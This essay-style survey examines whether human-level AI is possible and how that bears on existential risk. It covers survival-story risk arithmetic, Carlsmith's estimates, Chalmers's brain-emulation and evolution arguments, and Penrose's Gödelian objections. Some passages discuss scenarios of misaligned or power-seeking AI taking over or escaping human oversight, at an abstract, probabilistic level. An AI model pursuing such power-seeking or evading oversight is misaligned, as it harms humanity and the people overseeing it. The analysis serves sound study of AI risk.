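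Other reasons for expecting a technical plateau are doubts about the methods of the time, not about whether AGI is possible. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, argued in 2024 that making them bigger would never produce AGI. Other researchers worried that developers would run out of human-written text to train on, and that models would learn badly from text written by AI. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter for the next few decades but hardly for the next few thousand years. They also point out that greater computing power had improved models predictably, and that AI of roughly human ability could help to design its successors.

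Cappelen and colleagues blur the distinction in one passage, where they write that a technical plateau, unlike a ban, implies "some in principle reason" why sufficiently powerful AI would be impossible. But their own definition requires only that researchers never work out how to build it because the science is too difficult, which could happen even if such AI is possible. They also allow that progress might stall for lack of money, and let the reader decide whether to call that a technical or a cultural plateau.

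If researchers can't overcome an obstacle for thousands of years, it protects us almost as well as an impossibility would, but one that lasts until 2070 may only delay the risk. Someone could follow Carlsmith in giving a 35% chance that APS systems will not be feasible by 2070, yet give only a 1% chance of a permanent plateau.

A proof that human-level AI is impossible would not guarantee a technical plateau either. Cappelen and colleagues count something as a plateau only if AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether by itself or in the hands of terrorists. A system with narrower abilities than a human's might still be that powerful.

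### The arithmetic of survival

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to layers of protection, each with holes in it. Humanity survives if any one layer works. To estimate the risk, a person first gives the probability *t* of a technical plateau, then the probability *c* of a ban if there is no technical plateau, then the probability *a* of alignment if there is no plateau of either kind, and finally the probability *o* of successful oversight if all the others fail. The risk of destruction is

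(1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

They calculate this for five imaginary people. The last column of the table, which is not in their paper, shows what the risk would be if each person ruled out a technical plateau.

| Person | *t* | *c* | *a* | *o* | Risk of destruction | Risk if *t* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
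| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 24% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Ruling out a technical plateau divides the estimated risk by 1 − *t*. This makes a large relative difference only for people who thought a plateau was likely. The strong optimist's estimate grows tenfold, but only to one in a thousand. Accepting the possibility premise would have a smaller effect than these figures suggest, because someone who accepts it can still expect a plateau.

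Moderate disagreements about each layer multiply into an enormous disagreement about the overall risk. The pessimist's risk of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this factor to the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the strong optimist and 34% for the pessimist.) Giving each story a probability between 5% and 25% implies a risk between 32% and 81%, although Cappelen and colleagues put the lower end at 24%.

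Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that optimists have to be very confident to avoid this conclusion. In their example, someone puts the chance of a plateau of either kind at 80%. To keep the risk below 5%, this person must also believe that alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of saving humanity if there is no plateau, because 20% × 25% = 5%.

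But 75% is less demanding than it sounds, because a person reaches it by giving alignment an even chance, and oversight an even chance if alignment fails. Someone who gives each of the four stories 53% already has a risk slightly below 5%. The arithmetic does make it harder to defend the view that the risk is negligible, since a risk of one in a thousand requires about 82% for every story. It doesn't show that a risk of 3% or 4% is unreasonable.

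### Whether multiplying many steps misleads

People are often reluctant to say they are 99% sure of anything. If someone gives 90% to each of six premises merely out of caution, the product is 53%, and each further premise would lower it. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares suspected in his comments that it had made even his own 77% too low. People may also fail to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier premises turned out to be true. For example, if power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, attempts to control it have probably been going badly for some time.

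Carlsmith discusses both problems and adds a third, that the conclusion could be true even if some of his premises are false. For example, developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He tries to correct for the first two problems by restating the argument with fewer premises, and by estimating the chance that things go well instead of badly. All these versions also give about 5%, but he doubts that they are much of a check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

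His main reply is that using fewer steps can mislead in the opposite direction. Some events do require many things to happen, and a person who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook several of them. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he said he did not see giving up dividing claims into parts as a solution.

Multiplying cautious probabilities also makes the risk look small when the steps lead to disaster and large when they lead to safety. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland criticizes Carlsmith for asking how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching such a state takes four successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of reaching it is then only 41%.

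The survival stories have this second problem. In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung points out that people who overlook a way to survive will overestimate the risk. For example, many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned, might keep one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as an unusual case of oversight, but Dung notes that it requires no human oversight. He concludes that lists of survival stories give upper bounds on the risk and arguments like Carlsmith's give lower bounds, so people should use both. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

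In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and are happy to add Dung's case as a fifth story. They doubt they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a canceled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but probably not. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no such experience of civilizations dealing with extremely powerful AI.

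People are also unsure of their own estimates. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, models this uncertainty statistically and finds that it moves most of the distribution toward low risk. To see how this can happen, suppose that a catastrophe requires two steps, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Each step averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The four possible combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so in three cases out of four the risk is below 10%. But the average of the four is still 25%, and the average is usually what matters to someone deciding whether to buy protection against a disaster.

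None of these corrections brings people's estimates close together. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, the reviewers of Carlsmith's report used the same framework, and their estimates still differed by a factor of about a million.

### From possible to likely enough to act on

The possibility premise is compatible with every risk estimate in the tables above, from 0.01% to 72.9%, so it does not show by itself that the risk is serious. A skeptic may object that arguments about AI risk go from "this could happen" to "this is likely enough to act on" without justification. That is true of anyone who infers a serious risk from the premise alone, but not of Carlsmith, who gives a separate reason and a separate probability for each step of his argument.

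The same slide can still happen within a step, when someone gives a claim 20% or 40% because they cannot refute it. Carlsmith had a similar worry. His whole scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are generally wrong. Also, the people he discussed it with most were already concerned about AI. He tried to allow for both points in his numbers but had no exact way to do so.

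Cappelen and colleagues want skeptics to carry more of the burden of proof by explaining how humanity will survive. This demand is useful against skeptics who assume survival by default without examining it. But one of the four stories could still come true even if nobody can say which. Dung takes the more balanced view that neither side may assume its position is correct until someone proves otherwise. In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues say their challenges to alignment are reasons to think it less likely to succeed, but do not prove that it will fail.

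Some people mistake a warning about a risk for a prediction. The mathematician Olle Häggström reports in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* that he has met science professors who had great difficulty telling the two apart. He thinks there is a substantial risk of an AI apocalypse within about a decade, but he does not claim that it will happen, and he lists a severe technical obstacle as one thing that might prevent it.

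A risk does not have to be likely to justify action. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But even under the precautionary principle, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised in response to Cappelen and colleagues, decision-makers should avoid policies only when serious harm is sufficiently likely. The likelihood required depends on how bad the harm would be and what we would give up to prevent it. A ban on all machine learning would need a much stronger case than a program of safety research, but showing that human-level machines are possible would not be enough to justify either.

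## David Chalmers's arguments from brain emulation and evolution

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave two arguments for the possibility premise that do not depend on expert agreement. One starts from the prospect of copying a brain in a computer, and the other from the fact that evolution produced intelligence without foresight.

Chalmers's arguments from brain emulation and evolution are part of a longer argument that machines will become far more intelligent than people. They support only its opening claim, that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI by about 2040, but he gave it a better than even chance by 2100.

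A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking that ability does not count as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be the almost trivial claim that there will be AI unless something prevents it. So a ban of the kind that Cappelen and colleagues call a cultural plateau would be compatible with Chalmers's argument, whereas a technical plateau lasting many centuries would show that he was wrong.

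### Copying a brain

The emulation argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

In Chalmers's argument, a machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every organ other than the brain seems to be a machine in this sense. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly the same patterns of behavior.

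Chalmers points out that a brain controls behavior by sending signals to muscles, and that a computer can send signals too. Bengio left out this step when he reasoned from brains to computers. Chalmers also avoids Searle's objection, because in this argument he measures intelligence entirely by behavior.

Chalmers gives two reasons for thinking that people will be able to emulate a brain. The first is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it could emulate any machine by simulating all of its smallest parts. If that is true of brains, it establishes the possibility premise, but it gives no reason to expect success within centuries, since a particle-by-particle simulation might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit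 in sight. This reason does bear on when emulation might happen, but it extrapolates from past progress.

Some critics deny that a computer could emulate human thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, argued that the brain does not work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies to both Dreyfus and Penrose that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer. He takes more seriously the view that something nonphysical affects what the brain does, because people might be unable to reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this view but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

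### How much computing power a brain is worth

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, according to the McGovern Institute, a brain research center at MIT, more than 100 trillion connections between them. These connections, called synapses, pass signals from one neuron to the next. Suppose that each of 100 trillion synapses carries one signal a second, and that a computer needs ten arithmetic operations to model the effect of each signal. Modeling the whole brain would then take 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.

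Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating this. He gave most weight to estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks, and found a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second plausible. He also considered scaling up from artificial systems that do the work of one part of the nervous system, such as the retina, and using the brain's energy budget to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed at under 10%. He warned that little of the evidence was conclusive and that the experts he consulted may have leaned toward low numbers.

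In 2020, a chip that performed about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second cost around $10,000. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025, performs more than 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second at the reduced precision common in AI. One such chip exceeds Carlsmith's middle figure, and about fifty would reach the top of his range.

Memory is a tighter constraint. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model of a mouse brain needs about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra chip can easily supply the operations but has only 0.288 terabytes of memory. The report allows 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron. If human neurons need the same, a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of these chips, and the chips would also have to exchange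 data fast enough to keep up. That computer would be very large but not unprecedented, since Bengio put the clusters that trained the language models of 2023 at 10,000 processors.

### Why a fast computer is not enough

A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program to be intelligent. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Carlsmith likewise assumes the software is already available when he estimates how much computing power is enough.

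Developers create machine-learning software by training it, which takes far more computation than running the trained system. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to label a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup>, a billion times as many, to train. A chip that could run a human-level system might therefore be far too slow to train one.

Studying the brain might not reveal its program either. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of a simple microprocessor, the 6502. They could observe and alter every part of it, which no one can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

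Emulation is attractive because it might make such an account unnecessary. If engineers copied every relevant part of a brain and the way each part responds to the others, they would copy the program too, whether or not they understood it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers suggests that brute-force emulation could come first and that researchers could then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy. To build the copy, though, engineers would need to know which parts are relevant and measure them.

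### From roundworms to mice

Zanichelli and colleagues define emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. They require an emulation to produce the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes, and they call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up.

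The table shows how far researchers have come with four animals. The neuron counts are from the report's website, State of Brain Emulation Report (2025).

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the synapses | Computer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | Crawling and simple sensing in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, for a female brain and a male nervous system | Whole-brain models that predict some circuits for feeding and grooming |
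| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Detailed models of patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter of cortex, mostly unchecked | Greatly simplified simulations near human scale, run to test feasibility |

The roundworm is the most discouraging case for brain emulation. Biologists published a connectome, or map of its nervous system, in 1986, after 15 years of work. The OpenWorm project has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011. Its virtual worm can crawl, but it cannot yet learn or find its way by smell and temperature as a real one does. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, also reproduces the worm's zigzag path toward a target.

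These projects are held back because a wiring diagram leaves out how strongly each neuron affects the others, not because they lack computing power. A modern computer can easily handle 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals traveled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the synapses.

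In 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced what it considers the first full emulation of a fruit fly brain in a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a model of over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual fly, which then showed several behaviors. The model is much larger than those in earlier work on the worm's 302 neurons. But lifelike movement does not show that the model works by the same internal causes as a fly, as emulation in the stricter sense requires.

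The 2025 mouse reconstruction contains about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's whole brain, and 523 million synapses, ten times as many as the fly's. For mapping the other 99.8% of the mouse brain, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, of $200 to $300 million for the images and another $7 to $21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons. But the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human map would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, or $86 billion at the $1 that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects for around 2030.

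Researchers with a complete map of a brain would still have to work out what its neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even a worm's, with enough precision to see single spikes. They expect recordings of whole mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to infer a human neuron's behavior from its structure. Researchers hope to learn how by mapping the structure and recording the activity of the same small animals' brains. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes an early dataset of this kind for a single zebrafish larva.

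These obstacles make it hard to believe that a human emulation is close, but none of them suggests that emulation is impossible in principle. It therefore matters a great deal how much time Chalmers allows. In his reply, he expects people to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He adds a century for any remaining structure that matters and another for the body and its surroundings, and admits that these are "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

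### What neuroscientists expect

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says scientists believe that human brain emulation is "a matter of when, not if", and probably a few decades away. Unlike most such claims about expert agreement, this one can be compared with a survey.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 had presented at a conference on computational neuroscience. Only 12% of the memory experts and 7% of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of respondents did not finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people's views on emulation probably did not draw them to the survey.

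The survey asked participants to imagine that someone had preserved an animal's brain almost perfectly with chemicals and cold, and had mapped its structure in detail. Researchers also had recordings of brain activity from other members of the species. Participants estimated how likely it was that the researchers could in theory create an emulation that accurately reproduced the original brain's long-term memory behavior. The median answer was 40%, and it rose to 62% when the researchers also had recordings from the same animal.

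These figures count less against the emulation argument than they seem to, because the question required an emulation that remembers what a particular dead person knew, while Chalmers needs only a model that behaves like a human being. A neuroscientist who thinks that preservation destroys memories could give a very low answer and still expect someone to build a working human-like emulation. Respondents were also more divided than the medians suggest. When asked a related question, whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, their answers clustered around 10% and around 75%.

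Participants' forecasts are more relevant. The median participant gave an even chance of emulating a roundworm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Participants could also answer "never", and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report that only 10.3% put the chance of anyone ever emulating a human below 10%. This suggests that few neuroscientists dismiss the idea. But their forecasts are still far from "when, not if", and the median participant gave only a 10% chance of success by 2075.

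### What evolution shows

Chalmers's other argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced human intelligence by blind variation and selection, whereas people can plan, so they should be able to reach the same result much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared building intelligent machines to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an airplane.

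Evolution made intelligence out of living cells, though, so its success does not by itself show that intelligence can exist in silicon. Showing that requires the emulation argument or something like it. Evolution adds a reason to think that a design for intelligence is not hopelessly hard to find.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, question even that. Even if intelligence required so much luck that it evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, anyone who wondered about the matter would live on a planet where it had evolved. The fact that humans exist therefore does not, on its face, show whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never. If it almost never evolves, engineers who imitated evolution might need the same luck.

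How serious this is depends on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favors hypotheses with more people. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, and seeing the number exactly cancels that advantage, leaving the odds even.

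The self-indication assumption mostly removes the worry, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains far more observers like us. But the assumption favors easy evolution so heavily that hardly any biological evidence could outweigh it, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to this. If we accept only the self-sampling assumption, we need evidence that we wouldn't have been certain to see regardless of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

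One source of evidence is intelligence that evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities on their own branches. Humans could have existed without these other species evolving intelligence, so their abilities suggest that it is not exceptionally hard for fairly clever animals to evolve from ones with simple nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about the earlier and later steps. All these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and only the human line reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have kept rivals from emerging. A crow's brain may also work in a way that would not scale up.

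The timing of evolution also offers evidence about how many hard steps led to intelligence. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In those cases, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and about the same amount of time is left at the end. Plenty of time left over therefore suggests few hard locks. In the corresponding model of evolution, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which may have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven hard steps, intelligence would have appeared this early on only 21% of the planets where it evolved, and with twenty, on about 1%.

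This makes it unlikely that our evolution depended on dozens of very improbable steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one such step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But a single step could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter had used the same timing to argue that intelligence is rare, since we appeared fairly late in the period when Earth can support life.

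Rerunning evolution on a computer would be impractical without enormous shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, although their own inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer they mention performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, but nobody knows whether this would reduce it by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

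In his reply, Chalmers accepts that these doubts make the evolution argument secondary, and he relies mainly on emulation. But the doubts are all about how hard intelligence is to produce. Even if humans arose by a one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> accident, they are still physical systems with human-level intelligence. Engineers, unlike evolution, can also study a working example.

### Reaching the same place by another road

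Any computer program that matched people at all cognitive tasks would prove the possibility premise, even if it worked as differently from a brain as Deep Blue did, and even if no one ever emulated a roundworm. Failure to emulate brains would therefore weaken one argument for the premise without giving much reason to think it false.

In 2010, Chalmers named machine learning as another possible route to human-level AI, and it has so far gone much further than emulation. In 2020, Carlsmith illustrated what a human brain can do with the example of writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour. AI systems now do this routinely, and building them did not require copying a brain. Such successes support the premise directly, without any assumption about how brains work, but they do not establish all of it, because a machine might match people at programming and fall short elsewhere.

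The route to human-level AI also affects what comes after it. A more accurate emulation of a human brain is only a better copy of a human, so Chalmers doubts that emulation alone would lead to machines more intelligent than people. Emulations running on fast hardware might help to invent such machines, though. He expects developers could improve a learning system much more easily, with a better algorithm or more training. Someone who accepts the possibility premise only because brains can be copied is therefore not committed to Bengio's further hypothesis that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people.

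## Two attempts to prove it impossible: Penrose and van Rooij

A proof that no computer can match a human being would outweigh any survey of experts. It would also rule out emulating a brain on a computer, however well neuroscientists understood neurons. Some critics of AI believe they have such a proof. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and, later, Penrose argued from mathematical logic that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no computer can. Van Rooij and her colleagues argued from computational complexity theory that nobody could train a machine to behave like a person.

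### From Gödel's theorem to the mathematician's mind

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove some truths of arithmetic. For each such system F, he constructed a sentence, now usually written G(F), which amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it would contradict itself. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true. A consistent F also cannot prove its own consistency, because the same reasoning within F would then prove G(F).

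In 1961, Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem separates minds from machines. A computer that produces mathematical proofs by following a program corresponds to some formal system, so the argument goes:

1. Suppose that a program captures everything a mathematician can prove. It corresponds to a formal system F.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, G(F) is true and F cannot prove it.
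4. The mathematician can follow steps 2 and 3, and so knows that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1.

The same reasoning applies to every program, so no program captures what the mathematician can do.

Penrose (1996) recalls that his view was close to "strong AI" until he learned the details of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student in the early 1950s. He later defended a version of Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996), he argues that anyone who believes in a set of rules must also believe a sentence that lies beyond those rules, so mathematical understanding cannot consist in following rules. He also applies the argument to programs that learn from experience, since learning by a fixed procedure is itself a computation.

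### What the mathematician would have to know

Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent. To reach step 4, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and F might be as complicated as a human brain. The mathematician might then have to work out whether the program for a brain emulation with 100 trillion synapses would ever contradict itself.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that we should expect this if our reasoning is a sound formal system. We could prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", but we couldn't prove that F is consistent. He thinks Lucas's argument fails at this point.

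Penrose tried to close the gap by arguing that people could check F, see that its axioms were true, and be unlikely to rely on rules of inference they found dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulated brain or a neural network doesn't come as a list of axioms and rules. It takes in a statement, processes it and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can always construct an equivalent list, but its rules might be as hard to judge as the simulated brain or network itself.

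*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect F. In Chalmers's simplified version, I suppose that I am F. I know that I reason soundly, so F must be sound, and so must F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F". G(F′) is therefore true. But F′ cannot prove G(F′), and I have just proved it using only F and that assumption, so I cannot be F. Chalmers found this argument much more challenging than Lucas's and complained that most commentators had missed it.

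His answer, which he developed with Daryl McCullough, is that the trouble comes from the words "I know that I reason soundly". Take any reasoner that can do arithmetic, knows what it believes, draws the obvious conclusions from its beliefs, and is certain that those beliefs are consistent. By Gödel's method, we can construct a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". Then:

- If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it did not believe G. It would also believe that it did, because it knows what it believes. Its beliefs would be inconsistent.
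- The reasoner can work this out. It therefore knows that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe G, which is exactly what G states.
- Since it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that G is true, and so it believes G.
- Its beliefs are therefore inconsistent.

None of these steps requires the reasoner to be a computer. A mind that ran on uncomputable physics would reach the same contradiction, so the contradiction cannot show that minds are not computers. Chalmers concludes that our reasoning may well be sound, but that we cannot be unassailably certain of this.

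### Penrose's reply

Penrose thinks the contradiction disappears if the reasoner may assert only whether particular computations ever stop. For example, a program that tries one pair of positive whole numbers after another, looking for an *x* and a *y* such that *x*² = 2*y*², will run forever. We know this because the ancient Greeks proved that no such pair exists. For a reasoner that is not a computer, "I do not believe G" is not a claim about whether a computation stops, so such a reasoner could trust all its own assertions without contradiction.

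This answers the charge that self-trust is always paradoxical, but it leaves Penrose with a weaker argument than he needs. If the reasoner is a computer, "I do not believe G" does become a claim about whether a computation ever stops, and the contradiction returns. So no computer can be certain, in the strong sense Penrose has in mind, that all its claims of this kind are true. But a computer could, without contradiction, have good reason to trust its own reasoning while allowing that it might be mistaken. Penrose's argument therefore depends on whether human mathematicians have the stronger certainty.

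Mathematicians make mistakes, and Penrose recognizes that Turing seems to have seen this as the way out of the argument. He answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that he is concerned with the ideal of everything people could in principle come to see by mathematical insight. He grants that it may seem "not unreasonable" to think of real mathematicians as computers striving for an ideal that no computer can reach, though he doubts that computers could get anywhere near it. This concession matters for the possibility premise because a machine with human-level intelligence only has to match real mathematicians.

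Penrose also accepts that people might be running a sound algorithm without being able to recognize it as sound, a possibility Gödel could not rule out. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, Feferman (1995) made several technical corrections. Penrose accepted them but maintained that they left his main argument intact. Feferman also pointed to the logician George Boolos's more cautious interpretation of Gödel's theorem, which says that if the mind is computational, there are equations whose solvability people can never settle. Penrose agreed that, put this way, such an algorithm did not seem out of the question.

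Penrose finds it implausible that natural selection gave our remote ancestors an algorithm for advanced set theory, since they had no use for the subject. He thinks it must have favored a general, noncomputational ability to understand. But natural selection could equally well have favored a general ability to learn and reason that *was* computational, and that people later applied to set theory. At this point Penrose is no longer proving that minds are not computers, but judging which explanation of them is more likely.

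### What Penrose rules out

Penrose does not reject the possibility premise. In an interview for Times Higher Education, *The ascendancy of man* (Patel, 1995), he said that physics might in principle let people build "a non-human (maybe not even a biological) device that is genuinely intelligent". He said that nobody knew how to do it, but that it would not be "via computing". In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) likewise read him as claiming that people could not construct artificial minds without new physics.

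Penrose expects to find this physics where the quantum behavior of very small things gives way to the ordinary behavior of large ones. He suggests that brains exploit it in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. A quantum computer would not be enough, because it still only performs computations, though perhaps faster.

Penrose accepts the premise, but he would disagree with most people who use it to argue that AI is dangerous, because they have digital computers in mind. He expected computers' lack of genuine understanding to show in their behavior, and wrote in his reply to the commentators that sensitive enough questioning would eventually reveal it, at least in most cases. He also told Patel it was "simply wrong" that neural networks trained for long enough would begin to develop qualities resembling human understanding.

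The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person says and does in a lifetime is finite, so some program could reproduce it all, if only by storing a reply to every possible question. Penrose answered that the table of replies would be exponentially larger than anything a person could store, and that whoever filled it in would need understanding to get the answers right. Both points seem correct. The table is a possible machine only in the weakest sense, since nobody could build it, and we could learn nothing from it about how to build a better one.

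### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Penrose thought people most clearly surpassed computers in mathematics, so a recent proof is a good test of his view. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed, which became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

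The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

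The proof does not refute Penrose's formal argument. The Riemann hypothesis is the kind of statement he was concerned with, since it can be restated as a claim that a certain program never stops, but he never denied that a computer could prove such statements one at a time. He claimed that for any given system, there is a particular sentence that people can see is true but the system cannot prove. The Riemann hypothesis is not that sentence for Lean, because Lean's axioms are enough to prove it. No human has shown that the corresponding sentence is true for a system as complicated as Claude or a brain.

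The checking itself shows how little anyone can do to certify their own reasoning. Two of the checkers have been proved never to accept a false proof, but that result relies on set theory. By Gödel's theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency, so anyone who doubts it would have to appeal to a stronger system. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust set theory, but those reasons do not provide the certainty that Penrose's argument requires.

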